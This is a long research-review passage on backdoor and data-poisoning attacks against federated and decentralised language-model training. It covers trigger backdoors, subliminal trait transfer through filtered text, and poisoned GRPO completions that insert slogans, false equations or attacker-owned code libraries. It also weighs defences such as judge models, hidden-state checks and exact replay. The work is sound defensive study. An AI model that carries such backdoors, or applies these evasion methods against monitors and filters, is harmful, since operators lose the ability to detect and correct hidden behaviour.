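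In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious workers took part for 400 rounds and then left. Simple backdoors gradually faded, but one that the attackers had optimised for persistence lasted more than 1,000 further rounds. Those attackers did more than alter data. *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of surveillance systems, also concludes that honest aggregation alone does not remove an embedded backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a malicious trainer can rebuild any network, at a similar size, so that further gradient descent doesn't change it.

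*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) studied how honest training and occasional checks work together. Unlike in federated learning, the model's owner picks one trainer at a time, and that trainer performs a whole training step on data the owner also knows. A malicious trainer can swap in poisoned data. The owner can check a step by repeating it, but this takes a lot of computation. The attacker doesn't know when training will end.

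In one experiment, 100 trainers, half of them malicious, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The malicious trainers added a small patch to pictures of dogs and labelled them as birds. After 10,000 steps, the backdoor worked 99.5% of the time, almost as often as with a single trainer (99.8%). When the owner checked a random 10% of steps and picked trainers less often after catching them, the backdoor's success rate fell to 7.2%. The simulated check caught 90% of the bad updates it examined and added about 5 seconds to a 187-second run. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 80% for all three models, so an accuracy test would not have distinguished them.

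Seddik and colleagues also model how the malicious share affects the outcome when the owner makes no checks. In their experiments, two malicious steps in a row were enough to plant the backdoor, and it took about 28 honest steps in a row to remove it. With these values, their formulas give the following:

| Malicious trainers | Chance that 28 steps in a row are honest | Share of the time that the backdoor works |
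|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 268 million | almost 100% |
| 10% | 5% | 64% to 95% |
| 1% | 75% | 0.3% to 25% |

The lower figures apply if one training step by an honest trainer undoes a partly planted backdoor, and the higher figures apply if it doesn't. Experimental results moved closer to the lower figures as the share of honest trainers grew.

Honest training may therefore be a useful defence when malicious trainers are rare, but the 28-step result comes from one artificial patch on one dataset. The checks depend even more on the setting. They detect a trainer that replaces the owner's data, but a federated server never receives its workers' data, so it can't check whether a worker has replaced them.

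## Fine-tuning a language model on data from many organisations

Instruction tuning takes a pretrained language model and trains it further on pairs of requests and answers, so that it learns to do what users ask. Organisations that hold private pairs, such as banks or hospitals, can tune one model together by federated learning. Most of these systems use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, so the workers exchange only the added parameters.

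Instruction data are harder to check than pictures of digits, because a request can have many good answers.

### Three workers that train on harmful answers

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some workers train on harmful answers in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 2 across ten workers with 500 examples each. Seven workers had data from real conversations between people and chatbots. The other three had harmful requests paired with answers that complied, either taken from the public dataset BeaverTails or written by another language model. Training ran for 100 rounds, with three of the ten workers taking part in each. The corrupted workers followed the training procedure exactly, so this is data poisoning in the strict sense.

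Ye and colleagues measured safety by giving the finished model a standard set of harmful requests and using a classifier called MD-Judge to assess its answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that MD-Judge rated safe when the honest workers' conversations came from the LMSYS-Chat dataset. The last three rows show results after the server repaired a model trained with plain averaging.

| Method | Harmful answers from a language model | Harmful answers from BeaverTails |
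|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, no attack | 66.15 | 66.15 |
| Plain mean | 11.35 | 25.96 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.62 | 26.35 |
| Median | 13.65 | 23.85 |
| Krum | 16.73 | 27.88 |
| Repair with an existing dataset | 34.32 | 44.23 |
| Repair with data from another model | 83.08 | 84.23 |
| Repair with data from the tuned model itself | 72.69 | 72.88 |

The model scored 4.19 for helpfulness on ordinary requests both without the attack and with the language model's harmful answers, so an operator who tested only helpfulness would not have detected the attack.

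In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its safety score was 75.77 with no corrupted workers, 20.77 with two out of ten, 14.81 with three and 7.69 with five, so the first two caused most of the drop.

### Why robust aggregation missed them

The small number of workers per round made this a hard test for robust rules. If the server picks three of the ten workers at random, corrupted workers are the majority in about 18% of rounds, and no rule that only compares messages can help in those rounds. But 29% of rounds have no corrupted workers, and the other 53% have one corrupted worker and two honest ones. A good rule should be able to handle that case if the corrupted update looks different from the honest ones.

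Ye and colleagues compared the directions of updates from ten workers and found no clusters. Six workers were honest and had conversation data from three collections, while four were corrupted and had harmful data from two sources. The aggregation rule Krum gave no weight to two of the honest workers.

Their explanation is that honest and harmful examples teach the model much the same thing. An honest example might pair a question about baking bread with a detailed recipe, while a harmful one pairs a dangerous question with detailed instructions. Both push the model towards answering directly and at length, without refusing. A worker with flipped labels, by contrast, pushes two output neurons in the opposite direction from the other workers, so the server can focus its checks on those neurons.

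Tao and colleagues found that a classifier can learn to distinguish honest updates from malicious ones. Before training starts, their server trains a simple linear classifier on updates already labelled as honest or malicious. During training, it uses the classifier's output to reduce the weight of suspicious workers. With three corrupted workers out of ten, the best version of the method raised the safety score from 14.81 to 77.12, while Multi-Krum reached only 20.58. Honest and malicious updates can differ in this way without forming separate clusters, because a classifier trained on labelled examples can find a difference too small to stand out in an overall comparison.

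The classifier needs examples of the attack in advance, so it may miss harmful data of a kind the server did not anticipate. It also needs access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In the best version, each worker trains a second add-on used only for detection. A worker that controls only its data can't interfere with this, but one that can send any message could presumably train the second add-on on clean data.

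### Repair after training

Ye and colleagues' own defence trains the combined model further after the last round, without trying to find the corrupted workers. The server runs 500 more steps on 1,000 examples, a mixture of harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers, which are included to preserve helpfulness. The server can take the examples from an existing dataset, have another language model write them, or have the tuned model write them itself.

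Examples from another model worked best for repairing the attacked model. They raised its safety score from 11.35 to 83.08, above the unattacked model's 66.15, and hardly changed its helpfulness. But on a simpler test that looks for tell-tale phrases in the answers, the repair recovered most of the loss but not all of it. That score fell from 82.88 to 43.27 with the attack and rose to 78.08 after the repair.

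This defence needs only the combined model, so it should also work with secure aggregation. However, it can correct only behaviour that the server's operator knows to train against. The operator knew that the model should refuse harmful requests, but might not know that a supplier had trained it to favour that supplier's products.

The safety tests also used plain requests with no hidden trigger. *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single participant in shared training reached an attack success rate of about 80% with a trigger, while the detection rate was about 7%.

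### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger training set weakens the effect of a few poisoned documents. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, in the usual proportion of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. Some of the smaller models also trained on half or double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

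The poison was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 means the text is noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200, whereas 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a share about 22 times smaller, but the backdoor worked equally well in both.

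Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The poisoned examples taught Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same pattern for an attack that makes a model reveal its training data. With 100 poisoned examples, the share of data that the attack recovered almost word for word stayed between about 6% and 7.5% as the training set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

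The result does not hold for every kind of poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of poison that gives a model a favourable opinion of something depended on the poisoned share of the data. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The reason for the difference may be that clean text can dilute a general opinion but almost never contains a rare trigger, so adding more of it does not correct the model's response to the trigger.

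Souly and colleagues trained all their models centrally and used simple triggers. They didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows, though in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that instruction tuning left about 40% of the poison's effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. This is somewhat encouraging, but that poison changed which of two named things a model preferred, and a backdoor may behave differently.

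### The same 250 documents among a hundred workers

Suppose 100 workers hold 10,000 documents each, a million in total, and one worker's data include 250 poisoned documents. These are 0.025% of all the data but 2.5% of that worker's. The table shows what happens as the federation grows and the rest stays the same:

| Workers | Corrupted share of workers | Poisoned share of all documents | Poisoned share of the corrupted worker's documents |
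|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.025% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0025% | 2.5% |

The error floor that Farhadkhani and colleagues proved falls roughly in proportion to the second column, and is about a hundred times smaller in the last row than in the first. If the fixed-number result carries over to federated training, the backdoor is equally effective in both rows. The two results are compatible because the floor concerns average loss, and the trigger almost never appears in ordinary inputs. A bound based on the share of corrupted workers is therefore of little use for assessing this kind of harm.

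The result probably carries over to at least the simplest kind of federated training, in which every worker sends the gradient of its full data. The poisoned documents account for 2.5% of the corrupted worker's gradient, and that worker accounts for 1% of the server's average. The documents therefore have a weight of 0.025% in the average, the same as if the server held all the data and trained the model itself.

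In real systems, however, workers usually take several steps between rounds, and the server may pick only some workers each round. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must be trained on poisoned data for a certain number of successive steps before it learns the backdoor, and a worker that the server seldom picks may not provide enough. It is therefore uncertain whether 250 documents would suffice in such a system.

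Capping the number of documents per worker would not help much here. The corrupted worker has no more documents than anyone else, and a cap low enough to exclude 250 poisoned documents would also remove more than 97% of the honest data. A tainted supplier could evade even that cap by selling two or three of the poisoned documents to each of the 100 workers.

### What reading the data can catch

Anyone who read the corrupted workers' data in Ye and colleagues' study would have seen the harmful answers, and a page that turns into gibberish is just as obvious. Automatic filters can also catch such cases. Draganov and colleagues tested two filters on a dataset in which a conspicuous trigger word accompanied the poison. One looked for unusually frequent words, and the other was a language model asked to judge the examples. Both found every example with the trigger.

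The two filters also raised false alarms on a clean dataset, where the first flagged 3.6% of the examples and the second 7.8%. At the higher rate, a filter searching a million documents for 250 poisoned ones would flag about 78,000 harmless ones.

In a federated system, each organisation has to run such filters on its own data, so they help only where the organisation is honest. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten honest organisations that each unknowingly held some poisoned data. When a tenth of each organisation's data was poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in a model trained without a defence. A detector designed for central training found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples when each organisation ran it alone, partly because a single organisation had too few examples to compare.

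Zhao and colleagues therefore combined the organisations' evidence. Each organisation groups its examples by the gradients they produce and sends the server a summary of the groups. The server compares the summaries and helps each organisation decide which group is poisoned. The method found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. It works only if every organisation cooperates honestly, so it complements defences against malicious workers but can't replace them.

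### Traits that pass through harmless text

Some poisoned data contain nothing that a reader could recognise as harmful. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), where they trained one language model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher). Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) describe the main result in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. A teacher instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and students trained on the lists chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Students also picked up harmful tendencies from their teachers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

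A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. Its answer to a question about numbers is a + b, and the strength of its preference for owls is b. Raising b to 1 produces a teacher with a preference for owls, and also changes its numerical answer to 1. A student that starts from the same parameter values and is trained only on the teacher's numerical answer must bring a + b to 1. Gradient descent raises both parameters equally, to 0.5 each, so the student ends up with half the teacher's preference for owls. If the preference depended on a third parameter instead, training on the numbers would not change it.

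*Subliminal Learning* proves a more general version. According to the summary by Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, if a student starts with the same parameters as the teacher, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether strict filtering of ordinary prose would prevent this. Their teachers rephrased sentences that had nothing to do with animals. One language model rejected any version that changed the meaning, a keyword filter removed references to the animal, and a second model checked samples of what was left. Students still named dolphins 19.1 points more often when the teacher favoured dolphins, and eagles 11.1 points more often when it favoured eagles. For three other animals the effect was under 4 points, and for one of those it was not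 statistically significant. When the teacher rephrased sentences that insulted dolphins, the increase for dolphins was still 18.1 points.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar failure with a trait that matters more for safety, a preference for destructive actions. A language model acting as auditor caught all five openly destructive test examples, but removed only one of 1,200 training examples that had already passed a keyword filter. The students' average rate of unsafe behaviour was 35.5% before the audit and 41.8% after it. The rise probably means little, since results varied widely between runs, but there was no sign that the audit reduced unsafe behaviour.

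### Teachers and students built on different models

In the original experiments, transfer through numbers largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same for the skill of counting letters. A student with the same base model as the teacher improved at counting letters by training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a student whose teacher had no special training.

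Other work in 2026 relaxed the condition. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models that differ in controlled ways. They counted the runs in which a student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal exceeded that of every comparison student. For models with 160 million parameters, they report:

| What teacher and student share | Runs in which the student exceeded every comparison | Median gain in those runs, in points |
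|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

So neither shared property is strictly necessary, but the effect is far weaker without them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found the same pattern in larger models. It trained two students on a million lists of numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student with the teacher's base model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a student from another family did so in a few per cent. Draganov and colleagues used ordinary prose instead of numbers and transferred hidden preferences between model families much more strongly. None of the data filters they tried reliably stopped the transfer.

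The original condition is less reassuring in federated tuning than it seems, because the server gives every worker the same model. An organisation that uses a copy of that model to write its training examples automatically meets the condition.

Researchers disagree about how reliable the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of a LoRA add-on, but Tang, Anand and Paulo observed transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model. This disagreement matters little for federated tuning, which mostly uses LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues also found that the effect largely disappeared when the standing instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same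 instructions and in 12.9% without any instructions, compared with 8.9% before training. This dependence on instructions suggests that a hidden trait may appear in some uses of a model and not in others.

### Data that are harmless until someone mixes them

If reading the data isn't enough, a consortium could train a trial model on each member's data and test how it behaves. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show that this can fail too. They trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a teacher that had instructions to answer in German. Every request for a list contained the name Michael. The resulting model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, written in response to requests without that name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

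An experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the reason. The poisoned pictures were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7. A network trained only on these examples of 0 to 4 can predict the label from the digit's shape and ignore the patch. When the training data also includes the same digits without a patch and with correct labels, only the patch distinguishes the ones labelled 7. Clarke and colleagues tested the network on other digits with the patch, which were not in the training data. It classified 9.8% of them as 7 when trained without the added clean pictures and 60.5% when trained with them.

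The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour, though it was smaller. A model trained on examples of a model cheating at its tasks, combined with instructions that invited the cheating, gave harmful answers 6.7% of the time under those instructions. Mixing in clean examples of similar tasks raised the figure to 15.7%.

Clean data of an unrelated kind had little or no such effect in most of the tests. But organisations often join a consortium because they hold the same kind of data. Although similar data among honest workers made a worker with flipped labels easier to spot, similar clean data can make the poison stronger here. Clarke and colleagues pooled the data in their experiments, so it is still unclear whether the effect is as large when a server averages separate updates.

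### Searching the model instead of the text

Egan and colleagues look for a hidden trait in the changes that training makes to a model. They take several datasets on different tasks, all written by the same teacher, and train a separate copy of the base model on each. If the teacher has a hidden trait, the trait should change every copy in much the same way, while the changes due to the tasks differ. The method finds the most consistent change and exaggerates it until the trait appears in the model's responses in unrelated conversations. An investigator can then identify the trait and remove the change. In tests with animal preferences, the method identified the trait without advance knowledge of it, and removing it barely reduced performance on the tasks.

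An organisation that buys several datasets from one supplier could use this method. It would be harder to apply on a server with one corrupted worker, because the server has only that worker's updates to compare, and their common features may simply reflect the worker's line of business.

Defenders can question the finished model without access to the workers' data or updates. When Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models directly about their preferences and loyalties, a language model judging the answers flagged a problem in every test, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. Questioning was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

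## Shared completions in decentralised reinforcement learning

Organisations that tune a language model on their own examples send updates to a server, where a robust aggregation rule can at least compare them numerically. In decentralised reinforcement learning, workers use the model to answer prompts and share the answers, called completions, as text. Each worker, or a central trainer, then scores the completions and computes gradients from them.

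A corrupted worker's message is therefore training data. Even a worker that ignores the protocol can only send text, so it can't ruin the model with one enormous gradient. But you can't take the median of twelve solutions to a maths problem as you can with twelve gradients, and a poisoned solution may have an ordinary score, which is the only number attached to it.

### How GRPO scores a completion

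Many of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes a group of completions, and a fixed rule scores them, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and properly formatted and 0 otherwise. GRPO turns each score r into an advantage:

A = (r − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training makes the tokens of a completion more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

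Suppose the prompt is "What do three pens cost at £4 each?" and the answers in four completions are 12, 12, 7 and 15. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If only one completion had been right, its advantage would have been 1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare correct answer has a stronger effect. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

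Now suppose the first completion opens with an irrelevant slogan and then solves the problem correctly. Its score and advantage are both still 1. GRPO applies that advantage to every token in the completion, so the slogan gets the same weight as the calculation. Training reinforces the same slogan each time, while the calculations vary from prompt to prompt.

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) trace the weakness to this single number. They note that some scoring rules check a solution step by step, but even these don't assess every word.

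### One corrupted worker in four

The main experiments used four workers, one of them corrupted. Each worker trained its own copy of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, either on simple maths word problems or on maths problems that the model had to solve by writing Python code. Each round used 32 prompts with 12 completions per prompt. The researchers ran 100 rounds and repeated each experiment five times.

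The corrupted worker had one of four goals. Success is the share of the honest workers' own completions that showed the planted behaviour, except in the last row, which concerns length.

| What the attacker wanted honest models to do | Task | Result without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Insert an irrelevant phrase | maths | almost 100% within 40 rounds |
| Calculate 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 as 5 | maths | about 90% |
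| Use a code library that the attacker might own | coding | just over 50% |
| Write needlessly long answers | maths | length more than doubled |

The figure for code probably understates the danger. Blagoev and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the model imported the library but never used its functions, even though importing a library in Python already runs code from it.

Some attacks would be easier to notice than others. The honest models' scores fell considerably during the code attack and slightly during the phrase attack. The false equation did little harm on most problems but sharply lowered accuracy on those that involved adding or multiplying 2 and 2.

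The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, though most took longer to succeed. Withholding the correct answers from the workers didn't help against the two attacks the researchers tried, because the corrupted worker could generate several solutions and use the most common answer. A standard penalty that keeps a model close to its starting state gave little protection and slowed honest learning.

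### Workers that choose their own prompts

Blagoev and colleagues distinguish two ways to divide the work. In "vertical" training, each worker picks its own prompts and writes the whole group of completions for each. In "horizontal" training, all workers answer the same prompts and each writes part of every group. With four workers, 32 prompts and 12 completions per prompt, a corrupted worker writes all 12 completions for 8 of the prompts in vertical training, and 3 completions for each of the 32 prompts in horizontal training. It writes 96 of the 384 completions either way.

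The difference comes from which completions GRPO compares the poisoned ones with. If a share p of a group is poisoned and scores 1, while every honest completion scores 0, each poisoned completion has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). Multiplying by p gives their combined effect, √(p(1 − p)). This reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the group is poisoned, and is still 0.4 when a fifth is.

With shared prompts and a quarter of each group poisoned, the combined effect is 0.43 if all the honest completions are wrong, about 0.19 if half are right, and 0.07 if nine-tenths are right. The poison therefore weakens as the honest models improve, which fits the slower attacks on larger models. This does not happen when one compromised worker writes the whole group, because the group then contains no honest completions.

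In the tests, when the corrupted share was very low, the phrase attack with shared prompts failed, while the false-equation attack with self-chosen prompts remained nearly as effective. Because the attacks also differed, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing prompts. When the researchers swapped the prompt arrangements with a quarter of the workers corrupted, the phrase and code attacks did about as well as before, and the long-answer attack did much better with shared prompts. Only the false-equation attack depended on choosing prompts, because it needs problems that naturally involve adding or multiplying 2 and 2.

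### Checking how probable each token was

If all workers hold identical models, each can run a completion it receives through its own copy and compute each token's probability. Blagoev and colleagues had their models choose each token from the 50 most probable, so an honest completion should never contain a token outside those 50. The check needs only one pass through the model, which takes much less compute than generating the completion.

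The check stopped the phrase and code attacks but not the false equation. A small model may well rank "5" among its 50 most likely continuations of "2 + 2 =", and training on poisoned completions that get through makes it even more likely. According to Gensyn's blog post about the work, *Hail to the Thief*, the check detected about 20% of the false equations.

The check also can't stop the long answers, because the trained model wrote every token in them. The attacker's only manipulation was to generate many completions and submit the longest of those with the highest score.

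Where workers train different models, an honest completion from one may look improbable to another, so the check does not apply.

### A judge model

The second defence uses a separate language model to judge whether a completion is correct and free of irrelevant or malicious content. If the completion fails this check, its score becomes 0. The defence works whether or not the workers' models are identical.

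With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the phrase and code attacks failed completely. The false equation spread until about round 50, and then the honest models unlearned it. The judge did not stop the long answers, which were correct and relevant. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a task-specific length limit, but this would also cut off honest solutions to unusually hard problems.

The result for code deserves some caution, because Gensyn's blog post says the team did not get the judge to work on code. The researchers also didn't test attackers who adapt their text to the judge, and they acknowledge that such attackers might succeed.

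The choice of judge made a large difference. The researchers tested several on poisoned maths solutions and on honest solutions from the dataset. The last column adds a calculation of how many rejections would be correct if 1% of completions contained a planted phrase and the rest were honest.

| Judge | Accepted with planted phrase | Accepted with false equation | Accepted when honest | Share of rejections that are right |
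|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 3.75% | 1.54% | 74.75% | 3.7% |
| 14 billion, no written reasoning | 86% | 19.44% | 95% | 2.8% |
| 7 billion | 38% | 7.4% | 83.2% | 3.6% |
| 32 billion | 37% | 1.23% | 96% | 13.7% |

The largest judge was the best at spotting false equations and accepted almost all the honest solutions, but it often failed to flag the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models focus on the mathematics.

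They also tried using the model in training as its own judge. Training rewarded it for solving problems but never for judging correctly, and it ended up accepting everything.

### Why most rejected completions are honest

If 100 of 10,000 completions contain a planted phrase, the 14-billion-parameter judge rejects about 96 of them, because it accepts 3.75% of poisoned texts. It also rejects 25.25% of the 9,900 honest completions, or about 2,500. Fewer than 4% of its roughly 2,600 rejections are therefore correct. If a quarter of the completions were poisoned, as in the experiments, 56% of rejections would be correct. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the share of completions that are poisoned.

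The judge is still useful as a filter. Only about four of the roughly 7,400 completions it accepts are poisoned, which lowers the poisoned share from 1% to 0.05%. But its wrongful rejections harm honest work. In the example with the pens, suppose the judge wrongly rejects one of the two correct completions. The scores become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the rejected completion's advantage falls from 1 to −0.58, so training discourages a correct solution.

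A single rejection is therefore poor grounds for expelling a worker, but the judge's decisions are far more informative when there is a record of who sent each completion. The judge would reject about 25 of 100 completions from an honest worker. If one worker had sent all 100 poisoned texts, the judge would have rejected about 96 of them. A worker that poisoned only a tenth of its completions would have about 32 rejections per 100, which is hard to distinguish from chance. These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent and equally common for every honest worker, but a worker with harder prompts or an unusual style could have many more rejections. The honest solutions in the test also came from a dataset, and the judge may treat text written by a half-trained model differently.

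### INTELLECT-2

The company Prime Intellect took a different approach to train a 32-billion-parameter model with computers contributed by strangers. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report that these workers only generated completions, while the company's own machines checked them and did the training. Each step used 4,096 completions, 16 for each of 256 prompts.

The main check, described in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), tests whether the worker ran the right model. Just before a language model chooses a token, its last layer produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Every 32 tokens, the worker records the 128 largest of these numbers, compressed to 258 bytes. A validator then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the results. The validator can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another, so checking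 the text can be up to 100 times faster than generating it.

The comparison has to tolerate small differences, because graphics chips round numbers differently. By one measure, running the same model and prompt on different hardware and software changed at most 28 of the 128 numbers. When somebody secretly added an instruction to the prompt, at least 67 changed. A threshold of 38 separated the two cases perfectly in these tests. Ong and colleagues warn that slight changes to a prompt or a model are harder to detect.

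The hidden states also don't show how the worker chose the tokens. A worker could take text from elsewhere, run the correct model over it and record genuine hidden states. INTELLECT-2 therefore has further checks:

- **Token probabilities.** If the text came from a smaller model, many of its tokens will look improbable to the correct one. Validators look for this pattern.
- **Endings.** A completion must either reach the maximum length or end where the model gave stopping a probability above 0.1. This catches workers that cut answers short to save computing time.
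- **Prompts.** A formula based on the worker's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions determines which prompts the worker answers. Validators can repeat the calculation.
- **Reported values.** Scores and advantages must lie within set limits, and files must have the right format.

If a file fails, the system penalises the worker and removes it from the pool. Validators don't need to check everything, because workers don't know which completions the validators will examine. If validators checked a random 10% of files, a worker that submitted 50 detectably bad files would have only a 0.5% chance of avoiding detection.

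Assigning prompts would make the false-equation attack harder, since the attacker could not choose suitable problems. The probability check should catch many planted phrases, but a plausible false equation could pass, as it did in Blagoev and colleagues' tests. A check on limits can't by itself reveal a wrong answer that a worker reports as correct.

INTELLECT-2 has some protection against needlessly long answers because each prompt specifies a target length. The score falls by 0.0003 for every token above or below the target, so a correct answer, which earns 1 point, loses 0.6 if it is 2,000 tokens too long. Jaghouar and colleagues introduced this penalty to let users control how long the model reasons, not as a defence.

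Verification usually took less than a minute in the run with shorter targets, so the checks are practical at this scale. The two main experiments compared target lengths rather than attacks, and therefore provide little evidence of how much deliberate poisoning the checks would stop.

### Replaying a completion exactly

A language model picks its tokens using random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who knows the model, the prompt, the settings and the seed should be able to regenerate a completion and compare it with the one the worker sent, so changing even a single word would expose the worker. Blagoev and colleagues say this could be a perfect defence where all models are identical, but they did not implement it.

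The difficulty is that chips round their results, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, the result rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different chips add in different orders, and a tiny discrepancy can change a token and everything after it.

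Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), also mostly at Gensyn, address this in *Verde* with a software library that fixes the order of the operations. On one type of graphics chip, the library made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters take 98% longer to generate text. The library worked only on single chips, and large models usually need several.

Verde also settles disputes between workers that ran the same job. Each worker sends short fingerprints of its intermediate results, and a referee finds the first point where they differ. If the job has 8,000 steps and the workers send 20 fingerprints at a time, three exchanges narrow the dispute to one step, because each exchange divides the range by 20. The referee then finds the first operation in that step where the workers disagree and repeats only that operation. The client gets the right result if at least one worker is honest. If all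 the workers send the same false result, there is no dispute and the referee accepts it.

This takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof, which Arun and colleagues say requires at least 10,000 times as much as the computation being proved. But it still adds a lot when writing completions is most of the work. In INTELLECT-2, writing took about 4.5 times as much computation as training. If training is one unit, repeating every completion once would raise the total from 5.5 units to 10, before counting the slower library. Random spot checks would take much less computation and could still deter a worker that stands to lose a deposit.

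The table shows which kinds of poison each check can exclude. The entries follow from how the checks work, not from tests of every combination.

| Poison | Hidden-state check | Token-probability check | Exact replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from a substantially altered model | yes | sometimes | yes |
| Improbable phrase added to a completion | no | yes | yes |
| Plausible false equation | no | seldom | yes |
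| Longest of many genuine completions | no | no | yes, if the worker can't choose the seed |
| Poisoned prompts or scoring rules | no | no | no |

The condition in the fourth row matters because a worker that picks its own seed can try many seeds and submit the completion it prefers, which will still replay perfectly. The system therefore has to assign the seed, just as INTELLECT-2 assigns the prompts.

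### Deployments in 2026

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes grail, a platform where anonymous volunteers wrote completions for shared training runs of models with 7 billion parameters. Validators compared fingerprints of the hidden states, and a central trainer used the completions that passed. Accuracy rose by about 50 percentage points on both a maths and a coding task. The fingerprint check excludes completions from outdated or modified models, but, as with TOPLOC, matching hidden states alone don't show how a worker chose its tokens.

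Training without a central trainer, the setting Blagoev and colleagues attacked, appears to have become less active. Participants in Gensyn's *RL Swarm* share completions and train their own models, but no official swarms are currently running, according to its software page. In the latest version, a fixed model scores each piece of code by predicting whether it is correct. Blagoev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no active decentralised system of this kind that paid its participants, so attackers may have had little reason to attack.

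Tools for exact replay have advanced further. In March 2026, Gensyn released one that, according to its *Introducing REE*, reproduces a model's output across supported hardware and issues a receipt tying the output to the model, prompt and settings. *EigenAI* (Alves, Patankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar service in which anyone can challenge a result within a set period and have protected hardware recompute it. Both are for running models in general, so a training system would still need to assign the seeds and decide how many completions to replay.

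### When the prompts are poisoned

Replay shows that a completion came from the right model and prompt, but not that the prompt was safe to train on. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates an attack through the training set in reinforcement learning where an automatic rule assigns the scores. A few poisoned examples contain a trigger and reward harmful answers while penalising refusals. The model learns the backdoor from its own completions, all of which would pass an exact replay.

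*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO essentially robust to false preference labels when a trusted operator runs the whole process. Preference labels record which of two answers a person liked better, and GRPO with a fixed scoring rule does not use them. The prompts and the scoring rule can still be poisoned. If outsiders can contribute these, the operator has to inspect them separately, as with any other human-written training data.

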